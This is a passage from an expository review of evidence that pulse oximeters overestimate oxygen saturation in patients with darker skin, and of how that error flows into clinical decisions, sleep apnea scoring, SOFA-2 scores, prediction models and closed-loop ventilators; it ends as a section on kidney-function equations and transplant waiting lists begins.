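The largest study uses records from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.5 million emergency department visits between 2014 and 2018 and compared Black and White patients who had the same oximeter reading. Black patients received less follow-up care. Stanford's *Pulse oximeter bias linked to gaps in care for Black patients* reports that the visits came from 105 facilities and that Black patients received supplemental oxygen less often.

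The oximeter's bias would not produce this result on its own. Suppose the device is correct for White patients and reads 1 point high for Black patients, and doctors give oxygen to 30% of patients with a reading of 92 and 20% of those with a reading of 93. At a true saturation of 92, a White patient has a 30% chance of getting oxygen and a Black patient has a 20% chance. The device's error carries through in full to the doctors' decisions, but because they treat patients with the same reading alike, a researcher who compares such patients will find no gap.

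Now suppose that doctors give oxygen to only 17% of the Black patients whose oximeters read 93. The treatment gap between Black and White patients with the same true saturation grows from 10 points to 13, and the extra 3 points come from something other than the device. Care after the reading can amplify the bias in this way. Black patients have less oxygen in their blood on average than White patients with the same reading, so doctors who allowed for the error would give them more follow-up care. Alsan and colleagues found that Black patients received less.

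The working-paper version, *Clinician Behavior When Skin-Tone Affects Test Results* (2025), states that bias "is propagated and amplified" in later care, while the published abstract has "potentially amplified". The softer wording seems right, because a gap in care between Black and White patients with the same oximeter reading can have several causes. White veterans may, for example, have more of the illnesses that lead doctors to order oxygen. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022), another study of veterans, found chronic lung disease in 57% of White inpatients and 43% of Black inpatients. Staff may also treat Black patients differently for reasons unrelated to oxygen. Either way, there is no sign that emergency staff as a whole were making up for the oximeter's error.

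### Who gets the blood test

Most earlier studies needed both an oximeter reading and an arterial blood gas test, the laboratory analysis that gives SaO2, for each patient. In the veterans' emergency departments, staff put an oximeter on everyone at intake, but doctors decide who gets the blood test, partly based on the oximeter reading. A study of paired readings therefore includes only the patients whom a doctor chose to test.

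Doctors order arterial blood gas tests less often for Black patients in intensive care than for comparable White patients. *Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex* (Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues, 2025) examined 184,178 intensive care admissions in 161 US hospitals, and 35% of the admissions had a blood gas result. After adjustment for the severity of organ failure, hospital, age and other factors, the odds that a Black patient had the test were 0.859 times those of a White patient. At that ratio, if 36% of White patients get the test, about 33% of comparable Black patients do. Black patients also waited longer for a first test and had fewer repeats.

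Reassuring readings may account for some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Women also had fewer tests than men, a difference that skin pigment cannot explain.

Uneven testing can distort a study of paired readings in either direction. For example, 100 White and 100 Black patients might all read 94, with 10 in each group having dangerously low oxygen. If doctors test 20 of the White patients but only the 12 Black patients who look sickest, they might catch 4 of the 10 in each group. The records would then show hidden hypoxemia in 20% of the White patients tested and 33% of the Black patients tested, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. When a low reading prompts the test, the distortion runs the other way and the device looks more accurate than it is.

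The problem becomes serious when researchers extend results from tested patients to everyone else. Valbuena and colleagues defined hidden hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88% when the SpO2 was 92% or more, and found it in 19.6% of such paired readings from Black veterans and 15.6% of those from White veterans. These patients were on general wards, where Black patients had only 1.5 blood gas tests per 1,000 monitored days and White patients had 1.7. The researchers extrapolated from about 24,000 pairs to 54 million oximeter readings, and estimated that Black patients had 573,000 more episodes of hidden hypoxemia than if oximeters had worked equally well for both groups. The estimate assumes that untested patients had hidden hypoxemia as often as tested ones. Doctors usually order the test because something worries them, so the true number is probably much lower.

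Valbuena and colleagues also tested whether a doctor can use one blood test to judge how far to trust the same patient's later oximeter readings. They found 3,016 patient days with two pairs of oximeter and blood readings. When the first pair agreed closely, a White patient whose oximeter later showed 92% had a 2.7% chance of hidden hypoxemia. When the first pair was among the third with the largest disagreement, the chance was 32%. So one comparison does help estimate the error in a particular patient. For Black patients whose first pair agreed closely, the estimate was 12.9%, which suggests that a good first result is less reassuring for them. But the margin of error runs from below zero to 29%, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

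Alsan and colleagues avoid the selection problem by comparing patients on the oximeter reading alone, which every emergency patient has, but they therefore don't know the true saturation of most of these patients. They have to rely on other research to show that Black patients have less oxygen at a given reading, and some of that research uses paired readings with the same selection problem. The EXAKT study by Martin and colleagues gives firmer support because its patients had blood samples taken regardless of what the study devices showed.

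### Delays in covid-19 treatment

Researchers could see the link between reading and treatment more clearly during the pandemic, because hospitals used a saturation cutoff to decide who qualified for two drugs. At HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital chain, patients qualified for the antiviral remdesivir and the steroid dexamethasone when their saturation fell below 94%. National recommendations were similar.

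In 2022 Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins, used a statistical model to predict patients' arterial saturation. They concluded that oximeters had delayed doctors in recognizing that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity*, a paper on eye disease in premature babies, reports a median extra delay of one hour for Black covid-19 patients whom doctors eventually recognized as eligible. A model's predictions are weak evidence of what happened to patients, but the group's next study used measurements.

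*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used records from 186 HCA hospitals. Among 8,635 patients who did not seem to need treatment on admission and later had a paired reading, the researchers counted a need for treatment as missed when arterial saturation was below 94% but the oximeter showed 94% or more. The odds of a missed need were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.18 times as high for Hispanic patients. Patients with a missed need got their first drug after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose oximeter also showed low oxygen. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high.

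The delay of 0.8 hours is modest, and the groups being compared were not quite alike. Patients whose oximeter also read below 94% probably had lower oxygen on average, and doctors treat sicker patients sooner. Patients with a missed need also died slightly less often, which fits with their being less ill to begin with, though the difference could be chance. However, the analysis included only patients who had a blood test that could expose the oximeter's mistake. Fawzy and colleagues point out that people who never had one may have done worse.

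Race made no significant difference to the delay or to readmission once the analysis accounted for the missed need. White patients with falsely high readings were also at risk, but Black patients had such readings more often.

The estimate for oxygen itself is much larger. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* (2023) used records from Sutter Health, a hospital system in Northern California, where oximeters overestimated saturation by 1% more in Black patients than in White patients. Among 8,735 adults who came to an emergency department with covid-19, this difference was associated with a 4.5-point lower chance of getting supplemental oxygen and a delay of 278.5 minutes (about 4.6 hours) before it started. For dexamethasone, the chance was 3.1 points lower and the delay was 37 minutes, close to the 48 minutes in the HCA hospitals.

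It may seem odd that an error of one point could cost more than four hours. But when a patient is slowly getting worse and staff act at a fixed limit, the delay depends on how fast the saturation falls:

delay = bias ÷ rate of fall

If a patient's saturation drops by 5 points over a day, an oximeter that reads 1 point high will reach the limit 4.8 hours late. If it drops by 5 points in an hour, the delay is 12 minutes. The same error therefore causes the longest delays in illnesses that worsen gradually, as covid-19 often did. This model is rough, and the Sutter figure is an association in medical records, but the calculation shows that a delay of that size is plausible.

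The letter *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen* notes that covid-19 guidelines recommended steroids for patients who were receiving oxygen. If a high oximeter reading delayed the oxygen, it could therefore delay the steroids too, even if nobody checked the oximeter again.

Some evidence of harm comes from breathing rates, which can be measured without passing light through skin. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* covers 748 adults with covid-19 whom staff at a large teaching hospital had moved to intensive care. Oximeter readings at the time of transfer were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial saturation was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in the Black and mixed group and 91.6% in the Indian and Pakistani group. Average breathing rates were 26 breaths a minute in White patients and 30 or 31 in the other two groups.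 Staff seem to have moved patients at about the same oximeter reading, by which time the patients with darker skin were sicker. The fast breathing was visible without any device, but it evidently did not prompt an earlier transfer.

### Ventilation in intensive care

The strongest contrary evidence concerns invasive ventilation, a more drastic treatment in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the difference in ventilation between Black and White patients arises through their oxygen measurements.

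A plain comparison of ventilation rates cannot answer this, because Black and White patients also differ in age, earlier illnesses, laboratory results and the way staff treat them. Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram of the routes by which race could be connected to ventilation and tried to isolate one of them. The route runs through three values, SpO2, SaO2 and the difference between them. Their estimate compares two averages:

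effect through oxygen measurements = average outcome if patients were Black − average outcome if the same patients were Black but had the oxygen measurements of comparable White patients

Comparable patients have the same age, sex, earlier illnesses, laboratory results and vital signs. Nobody can observe the second average, so it has to be estimated with models. The first set of models learns from the records how ventilation depends on all the measurements, and which oxygen values White patients with a given set of results tend to have. It then replaces the original oxygen values with these and predicts ventilation. A second set of models reweights the real patients to resemble those with the replaced values. Combining the two sets makes the estimate "doubly robust", meaning that an error in one set has little effect on the estimate if the matching part of the other is accurate.

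The analysis used two public databases, eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States, and MIMIC-IV, which covers a single hospital in Boston. A negative number means less ventilation for Black patients through this route.

| Database | Admissions | Share of patients ventilated | Length of ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 37,222 | −0.21 percentage points | +2.3 hours |
| MIMIC-IV | 4,897 | −0.46 percentage points | +7.4 hours |

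Zhang and colleagues call the effect of two to five fewer ventilated patients per thousand negligible. They suggest that the oximeter reading has little weight in the decision to ventilate because doctors also consider much other information. The effect on time spent on the ventilator is clearer but harder to interpret. In both databases, Black patients were ventilated for longer when the oximeter read 90% to 95% and the true value was 10 to 20 points lower. This is what one would expect if hidden hypoxemia had let them deteriorate before they were ventilated. But the same pattern appeared in some patients whose oximeter read 10 to 20 points too low, which overestimated oxygen cannot explain. Zhang and colleagues mention racial differences in end-of-life care as a possible influence in Boston.

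The confidence intervals are narrow, about a tenth of a point either way for the Boston ventilation rate, but they are valid only if the diagram is right. The diagram is wrong if an unrecorded factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other results. Poor circulation is an obvious candidate, because it can disturb the oximeter's signal and raise lactate, one of the laboratory values in the model. The method also replaces both the true saturation and the reading, so the estimate combines the device's error with any real difference in oxygen between Black and White patients.

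The result conflicts less with the veterans' study than it first appears to. Zhang and colleagues included only patients who stayed at least a day and had an arterial sample within five minutes after an oximeter reading. These patients' doctors had the correct value on file at least once, so many of them could have discovered the error. Most of the intensive care admissions that Matos and colleagues examined, in a collection that included these two databases, had no blood gas result. The oximeter is often the only measure of oxygen available at emergency department intake.

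Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of the difference in oxygen values, while Alsan and colleagues hold the reading fixed and measure the difference in care that remains. A sensor error could therefore have a small effect on ventilation even if staff gave less care to Black patients with the same reading. A nurse who sees 93% may well decide about oxygen from that number, while a doctor deciding whether to insert a breathing tube will also weigh exhaustion, consciousness and carbon dioxide in the blood. The bias probably affects decisions about simple treatments more readily than decisions about drastic ones, though no study here tests both kinds of treatment in the same patients.

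### Sleep apnea scores

In obstructive sleep apnea, the throat narrows or closes repeatedly during sleep. A sleep laboratory reports the number of these events per hour of sleep as the apnea–hypopnea index, and an index above 5 generally means a diagnosis. An apnea is a near-total stop in airflow lasting at least ten seconds, and it counts regardless of the oximeter reading. A hypopnea is a partial drop in airflow, of 30% or more, that counts only if there is some further sign that it affected the sleeper.

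Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, describe the two rules used to score sleep apnea. One accepts either a 3% fall in oxygen saturation or a brief awakening on the brain recording, and the other requires a 4% fall. Both apply a small cutoff to the oximeter's readings for every event during the night, without a doctor checking each decision.

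The home oximeters in EXAKT also made real falls in oxygen saturation look smaller, which a constant bias would not do. If an oximeter shows only 0.85 points for each real point, a true fall of 4.5 points appears as 3.8, so the event does not count.

Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham in Boston looked for such losses in two long-running American health studies. They identified breathing events from airflow alone, then checked how many met the 4% criterion. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, and 20% lower in the Sleep Heart Health Study. When they scored severity by heart-rate response instead, they found no comparable gap. Higher heart-rate scores were also associated with more cardiovascular events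 or deaths among Black participants in both studies, while oxygen-based scores had no significant link to these outcomes.

A loss of that size could determine whether a patient near the cutoff is diagnosed. Someone with 6 hypopneas an hour and no apneas would drop to 4.8, below the cutoff. A patient with 40 events an hour would still be diagnosed, perhaps with a lower severity. The count of complete apneas would not change.

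Heart rate is a useful second measure because melanin does not affect it, but without arterial blood samples, these comparisons cannot show that the oximeter was wrong. Black participants may really have lost less oxygen in each event, perhaps because they started from a higher level. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* reports that average overnight saturation was 1.6 points higher in Black than in White patients after adjustment, while the index was about the same. Either an oximeter that reads high on darker skin or a real difference in oxygen would produce this result.

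Subramanian and colleagues reviewed 1,354 sleep studies at Boston Medical Center and found no racial gap in diagnosis. They had expected more Black patients than White patients to qualify under the 3% rule but not the 4% rule, but 10.3% of Black patients did, compared with 11.9% of White patients. Switching from the 3% rule to the 4% rule cut the average index by 21% for Black patients and 27% for White patients. An oximeter that understated drops in oxygen in Black patients should have produced the opposite pattern.

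The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 3% rule uses the same oximeter, so comparing the two rules will miss much of an error that affects both. Subramanian and colleagues counted diagnoses, which change only for people near the cutoff, while Azarbarzin's group counted events. The Black patients in Boston also had more severe apnea on average, perhaps severe enough to qualify despite a faulty signal. Still, the study used ordinary patients and the rules that decide their treatment, and a 20% loss of events does not necessarily mean a 20% loss of diagnoses.

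Azarbarzin argues for measurements that are accurate for everyone rather than different cutoffs for different races. Subramanian and colleagues want to retire the 4% rule because women in their study had about half the odds of men of meeting it. The 3% rule would also help a patient whose oximeter understates each fall in oxygen, because an event can count without a 3% fall if the brain recording shows an awakening. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and many private insurers recognize only the 4% fall.

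## Prediction models and ventilators that take oximeter readings as input

Unlike hospital staff, software has only the data it receives. Prediction models combine SpO2 with dozens of other values to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying, and some ventilators use SpO2 to set how much oxygen to give. A prediction model's other inputs can reduce the effect of an error in the reading, but a ventilator that sets the oxygen by itself relies on the oximeter alone.

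### Two models that differ in one input

To measure how much a wrong oximeter reading harms a prediction, researchers need to know what the model would have predicted from a correct one. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning under Counterfactual Thinking*. They used BOLD, a public dataset from American intensive care units that pairs arterial blood gas results with oximeter readings from the same five minutes. They trained and tested two copies of every model on 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients, giving one copy the oximeter reading (SpO2) and the other the arterial blood measurement (SaO2). Everything else was identical, including the patients, the settings and the other inputs, which covered age, sex, earlier illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and organ failure scores.

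The models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, whether the lungs would show any failure over the next 24 hours, and whether overall organ failure would worsen by at least two points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4.

The SaO2 copy generally did a little better, and its advantage was largest where the two measurements disagreed most. When the oximeter read 3 or more points above the blood value, recall for death in hospital was 0.63 with SaO2 and 0.59 with SpO2. Recall is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags, so out of 100 such readings from patients who went on to die, the SaO2 copy missed 37 and the SpO2 copy missed 41.

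Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, moved the other way. For the same group of readings it was higher with SpO2. Accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = share with the outcome × recall + share without it × specificity

Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the model classifies correctly. An oximeter that reads high makes every patient look healthier, so the model misses more deaths but raises fewer false alarms. In the full dataset, 24% of the readings came from patients who died. At that share, a fall of 0.04 in recall lowers accuracy by about 0.01, and a rise of 0.013 in specificity offsets this. If, among 1,000 readings, false alarms drop from 200 to 170 and the model misses 9 more of the 240 deaths, accuracy rises from 71.1% to 73.2%, so a hospital that chose between the models on accuracy would pick the one that misses more deaths.

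When the oximeter read too low, the SpO2 copy instead had higher recall and lower accuracy. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve hardly differed between the copies. That measure depends only on how a model ranks patients. An error that lowers everyone's estimated risk by a similar amount barely changes the ranking but pushes some patients below the cutoff.

### How much the comparison can show

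Martins and colleagues formed the 3-point group by the size of the error, not by skin tone. Such a group contains many patients with light skin whose reading happened to be high that minute, so bias and noise together caused the drop in recall.

When the researchers compared racial groups directly, the difference for Black patients was not statistically significant. Hidden hypoxemia, which they defined as SaO2 below 88% with SpO2 of 88% or more, affected 3.8% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. Among the 3,397 Black patients, that is about 35 more cases than the White rate would give, too few to change the group's average much, so the result is not surprising. Asian patients did show a significant drop in one combined measure of performance, from 0.55 to 0.51, but there were only 605 of them. The researchers also ran 60 tests by race for XGBoost, the better of the two types of model,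 and about three would be significant by chance.

*A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (Martins, 2024), a master's thesis, covers the same experiments in more detail. With logistic regression, a simpler type of model, most of the significant differences were among White patients. They made up 76% of the sample, so small differences were easiest to detect among them. The choice of oxygen measurement did not significantly change how unequally the models flagged the racial groups.

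The design probably makes the harm look smaller than it could be. Both copies received the patient's respiratory SOFA score from the previous 24 hours, which the original SOFA calculates from arterial blood. The SpO2 copy therefore had some correct information about oxygen that a hospital ward would not have if it seldom takes arterial samples.

The SpO2 copy also trained on oximeter readings and took its test on oximeter readings. Training can absorb the average error of a device, as with any constant bias, so the experiment measures only what remains. It does not show what happens when a developer builds a model on blood gas values, or on one brand of oximeter, and a hospital feeds it readings from another. In a logistic regression the error then passes straight into the result:

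change in log-odds = coefficient for oxygen saturation × bias

If a logistic model's coefficient for oxygen saturation is −0.1 per percentage point, a reading 2 points too high lowers an estimated risk of 30% to 26%. This would change the response only for patients whose estimated risk is near the cutoff that triggers it.

### Trying to correct the readings first

Martins tested three ways to repair the reading before the model uses it. The simplest takes the difference between SpO2 and SaO2 in the first pair of a hospital stay and applies it to all later readings. This made the readings worse on average. The reason is probably noise. If a patient's personal bias has a typical size of B and the noise in each reading a standard deviation of σ, then:

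typical error without correction = √(B² + σ²)

typical error after subtracting the first difference = √(2σ²)

The correction therefore helps only if B is larger than σ. With a bias of 1.5 points and noise of 2.5, it raises the typical error from 2.9 to 3.5 points. The first pair is still informative, as the study of veterans' repeated blood tests found. In this example, subtracting about a quarter of the difference works best and gives a typical error of 2.8 points.

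The other two methods trained a model to predict SaO2 from SpO2 and the rest of the patient's data. The version trained on every pair did better than the one trained on first pairs only, and it brought the readings closer to the blood values. Predictions that used the corrected readings improved much less. With logistic regression, most of the significant gaps in predicting death disappeared, but new gaps opened elsewhere. With XGBoost, the correction had no clear advantage. The correction did not help patients with hidden hypoxemia, and it introduced differences for patients whose readings had been consistent.

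A correction calculated from the patient's other data cannot add information to a model that already receives those data. A flexible model such as XGBoost can learn any useful correction from them directly. A model that minimises its average error also tends to predict ordinary values for rare patients, such as those with hidden hypoxemia.

*Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model* (2025) has the more modest goal of flagging readings that are likely to be wrong. Its model uses bedside information to predict when SpO2 exceeds SaO2 by 3 points or more, and temperature and heart rate were among the factors linked to such errors. The model performed poorly on a second dataset. A flag could still be useful because it could prompt a blood test, which adds new information.

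Martins also applied the two-copy design to thermometers. Temporal thermometers measure infrared radiation from the forehead. In 2022, Bhavani and colleagues reported that these thermometers detected fever less often than oral thermometers in Black patients but not in White patients. When Martins tried to repeat that study, the results for the two groups again went in opposite directions, but with only 67 of the 530 pairs from Black patients, the difference between the groups was not significant. Prediction models performed about as well with forehead temperatures as with contact temperatures. This is weak evidence that the thermometer's error is harmless, because the dataset had only 1,328 patients and the forehead reading missed a fever in just 64 of them.

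### Guessing race from vital signs

These models did not take race as an input. Developers often leave it out so that a model cannot treat groups differently, but the vital signs may reveal it anyway. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model reached an area under the curve of 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5.

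The oximeter reading was the most influential input. Velichkovska and colleagues then gave the models only heart rate, breathing rate and one measure of oxygen saturation. The figure was 0.72 with the oximeter reading and 0.60 with the invasive measurement. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while the invasive values were nearly equal, at 97.6% and 97.4%. Whether blood pressure was measured with an arm cuff or an arterial line made almost no difference.

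The oximeter is not the only source, though, because models that received just invasive measurements still reached 0.64. The researchers suggest that the severity score they used for matching may be less accurate for some groups, or that doctors choose patients for arterial lines differently.

Karli, Hilborn and Unluturk, in *Quantifying Racial Bias in SpO2 Measurements Using a Machine Learning Approach*, found a smaller role for the oximeter when a model had many more inputs. They used the original version of BOLD, which has one pair of oxygen readings for most patients. An XGBoost model distinguished Black from White patients with 72.6% accuracy, or 70.1% without SpO2. Creatinine (a waste product in the blood), region of the country and age all ranked above SpO2 in importance. Replacing both oxygen values with the difference between them gave 72.9% accuracy, so the racial information in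 the readings seems to lie in that difference, as one would expect if the device is the source.

Neither study tested whether a model that predicts medical outcomes uses this information. A model that can partly infer a patient's race could usefully learn to give less weight to a high reading in Black patients. It could also learn other patterns in the records, such as less treatment for Black patients, and repeat them. Both could happen even if race is left out of the inputs. The inference is also poorly suited to correcting the oximeter, because a high reading is evidence both that a patient is healthier and that the patient is Black. The model needs other inputs to tell these two explanations apart.

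### When the reading helps define the outcome

A prediction model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. Oximeter errors are more likely to distort records of organ failure than records of death, because identifying organ failure may involve an oximeter reading and recording a death does not.

The original SOFA score rates the lungs by dividing PaO2, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, by FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes (0.21 for ordinary air). A low ratio means that the lungs are working badly. This requires an arterial sample, and researchers have long proposed using SpO2 instead, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. The revised score, SOFA-2, makes the substitution official. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, tested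 it on 3.3 million intensive care patients in nine countries. It accepts a ratio of SpO2 to FiO2 when blood gas results are unavailable. Nasa, Battaglini and colleagues (2026), in *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited*, list the cutoffs:

| Points for the lungs | PaO2 ÷ FiO2, in mmHg | SpO2 ÷ FiO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 300 | above 300 |
| 1 | 300 or less | 300 or less |
| 2 | 225 or less | 250 or less |
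| 3 | 150 or less | 200 or less |
| 4 | 75 or less | 120 or less |

The highest two scores have further conditions about breathing support.

Suppose a patient breathes 31% oxygen and has a true saturation of 92%. A correct oximeter gives a ratio of 92 ÷ 0.31 = 297, which scores one point. An oximeter that reads 2 points high gives 303, which scores none. The error in the ratio is the bias divided by FiO2, here about 6.5. If patients with true ratios between 250 and 300 are spread evenly across that range, the same error would lower the score of about 13% of them by one point.

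The oximeter version is approximate even without a skin-tone bias. Nasa and colleagues quote a formula from an earlier study of patients with acute lung failure:

SpO2 ÷ FiO2 = 64 + 0.84 × (PaO2 ÷ FiO2)

At a blood ratio of 300, this conversion gives an oximeter ratio of 316. A patient with an oximeter ratio of 310 would therefore probably get one point from a blood sample and none from the oximeter. The conversion put about 30% of patients in the wrong severity category. The review also cites a study in which oximeters read too high in patients with severe sepsis (organ failure caused by an infection). The error was larger at low saturations.

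A good argument for the change is that a hospital without a blood gas machine can now give its patients a lung score. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis assessment framework* welcomes the clear rules for missing values, which are common where resources are limited. But the error most affects patients without an arterial sample, and American intensive care units take arterial samples from Black patients less often than from comparable White patients. These units will therefore use the oximeter version of the score more often for the people whose readings are more likely to be too high.

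Researchers also use the score to label patients. *Towards novel BIOmarkers to diagnose SEPsis (BIOSEP) in the emergency room*, the plan for a study of new blood tests for sepsis, defines sepsis as an infection with a rise of at least 2 SOFA points. Emergency departments do not routinely take arterial samples, so the researchers will use the oximeter ratio when there is no arterial sample. If an infected patient has one point for another organ and misses the lung point because of a falsely high oximeter reading, the study may record no sepsis. A blood test that correctly detected sepsis in this patient would count as wrong. Independent reviewers will judge each diagnosis, which gives some protection if they look beyond the score.

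An error in the outcome is harder to find than an error in an input, because the test data contain it too. Suppose that 200 patients in each of two groups develop lung failure, and the oximeter score records 160 of them in the first group and 100 in the second. A model that reproduces the recorded outcomes perfectly will have a measured recall of 100% in both groups, but its real recall will be 80% in the first and 50% in the second. Even the two-copy design would mislead here, because the SpO2 copy would probably predict later readings from the same oximeter better than the SaO2 copy would.

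Treatment records can also carry the error. If staff gave less oxygen to patients with falsely high readings, a model trained on those records to predict who will receive oxygen learns to underestimate these patients' need for it.

Oximeter bias can also enter a model less visibly, through missing tests. Martins and colleagues filled in missing blood results with the middle of the normal range, reasoning that doctors usually skip a test when nothing suggests a problem. Ranzani and colleagues also mainly assumed normal values for missing data. This common choice is often sensible, but if nobody ordered the test because the oximeter reading was high, the model receives two reassuring values, and the second was filled in only because of the first.

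### Ventilators that adjust the oxygen themselves

Staff usually set the oxygen on a ventilator by hand and change it when the oximeter reading drifts. In closed-loop control, the ventilator does this by itself. It compares the reading with a target and raises or lowers FiO2. A simple version follows this rule every few seconds:

new FiO2 = old FiO2 + k × (target − SpO2)

The constant k sets how strongly the machine reacts. FiO2 stops changing only when the reading equals the target. Since the reading is the true saturation plus the bias, at that point:

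SaO2 = target − bias

If the target is 94% and the oximeter reads 2 points high, the patient's true saturation settles at 92%. This does not depend on k or the condition of the lungs, as long as the machine can still raise or lower the oxygen. Noise makes the saturation vary around 92% but does not change the average.

For example, take a patient whose true saturation falls by half a point for each point of oxygen removed, and let k be 1. The ventilator starts at the right setting:

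| Adjustment | Oxygen given | True saturation | Oximeter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 94% | 96% |
| 1 | 38% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 37% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 92.25% | 94.25% |
| Final state | 36% | 92% | 94% |

No alarm sounds, because the display is on target. The lungs also look better than they would with a correct oximeter, because the patient appears to need less oxygen. The ratio of SpO2 to FiO2 is 94 ÷ 0.36 = 261 instead of 94 ÷ 0.40 = 235, so an error of about 2% in the reading causes an error of 11% in the ratio. This lowers the SOFA-2 lung score from 2 points to 1.

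The bias of a real oximeter varies, and in the home devices that Martin and colleagues tested it rose as saturation fell, so the shortfall should grow as the target gets lower. If a device reads 1 point high at a true saturation of 95% and shows only 0.85 points for each real point of change, a target of 94% leaves the patient at 92.6%, and a target of 90% leaves the patient at 87.9%.

### What the ventilator trials measured

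Atakul, Ceylan and colleagues (2024), in *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)*, tested such a system on 33 children in four Turkish hospitals. Each child spent two hours under automatic control and two hours under manual control, in random order, with a 30-minute break between them. The doctor chose one of four target ranges, from 94–98% down to 88–92%, which stayed the same in both periods. Hamilton Medical, which makes the ventilators, took part through its research department.

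The children spent a median of 95.7% of the time in the target range under automatic control and 65.6% under manual control. Average FiO2 was 32.1% under automatic control and 40.6% under manual control. Staff made about one adjustment an hour under manual control and almost none under automatic control. These are useful benefits on a busy ward, and there is no reason to doubt them for children whose oximeters read correctly.

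However, the trial measured success with the same oximeter signal that controlled the ventilator. An oximeter that read 3 points high would have produced equally good results while every child's true saturation was 3 points lower than intended. Comparing each child's two periods does not remove the bias, because it is the same in both. Atakul and colleagues also describe a higher ratio of SpO2 to FiO2 as better oxygenation. Part of that rise may reflect the lower FiO2, since extra oxygen changes saturation little once saturation is high.

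The trial also left out the patients in whom a bias would most likely appear. Atakul and colleagues included no one with skin darker than type 4 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from lightest to darkest. They also excluded children with poor oximeter signals and those on high doses of drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They acknowledge the gap in skin types and add that the targets may need adjusting even for the types they included, because melanin differs among them. The offset in these 33 children may have been small, because the sensor was Masimo's SET, which had a low overall error in the INSPIRE study, but the trial cannot confirm this.

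In a literature search before their own trial, Atakul and colleagues found 45 studies of automatic oxygen control, 38 of them randomized. Most were in newborns and only two were in children. All the systems worked from SpO2. Atakul and colleagues describe the systems' advantage over manual control mainly as more time in the target range, which is weak evidence about true saturation for the same reason.

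Nurses controlling oxygen manually rely on the same biased readings, but they tend to give too much oxygen. In the manual period the children spent a median of 14.2% of the time somewhat above the target range, compared with 0.3% under automatic control. In another trial, Oxy-PICU, staff were supposed to keep one group of children at 88% to 92%, yet the median reading was 94%. Atakul and colleagues see this overshoot as a problem that automatic control could solve. But if a child's oximeter reads 2 points high, a reading of 94% means a true saturation of about 92%, while a ventilator that held the reading at 90% would leave the same child at 88%. Precise control therefore removes a safety margin that had offset some of the oximeter's error.

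Raising the target for every patient by the size of the bias would give too much oxygen to those whose readings are correct, and Atakul and colleagues cite research that links both too much and too little oxygen with deaths in children's intensive care. Raising it for one patient requires an arterial sample, which can be hard to get from a child. If staff raise the target by the difference between the oximeter reading and a single sample, the bias cancels, but the noise in that comparison stays in the target for as long as they keep the setting. With noise of 2.5 points, averaging four samples would still typically leave the patient off target by 1.25 points, not much less than a bias of 1.5.

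## Estimated kidney function and the transplant waiting list

A formula can distort an accurate measurement as badly as a faulty sensor can. For about two decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function from a blood test with equations that gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood value, age and sex. The transplant system starts a patient's waiting time when the estimate falls to 20, so the higher results delayed the start for some Black patients by years. The system has since tried to credit them with the lost time, an unusual attempt to correct past decisions based on biased estimates.

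### From a blood test to a place in the queue

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors state it in millilitres, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. To measure it directly, staff inject a tracer such as iothalamate and collect timed samples of urine and blood, which takes hours. Laboratories therefore usually measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, and convert it to an estimated GFR (eGFR). The chain for a transplant patient is:

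creatinine → equation → eGFR → eligibility at 20 → waiting time → priority → transplant

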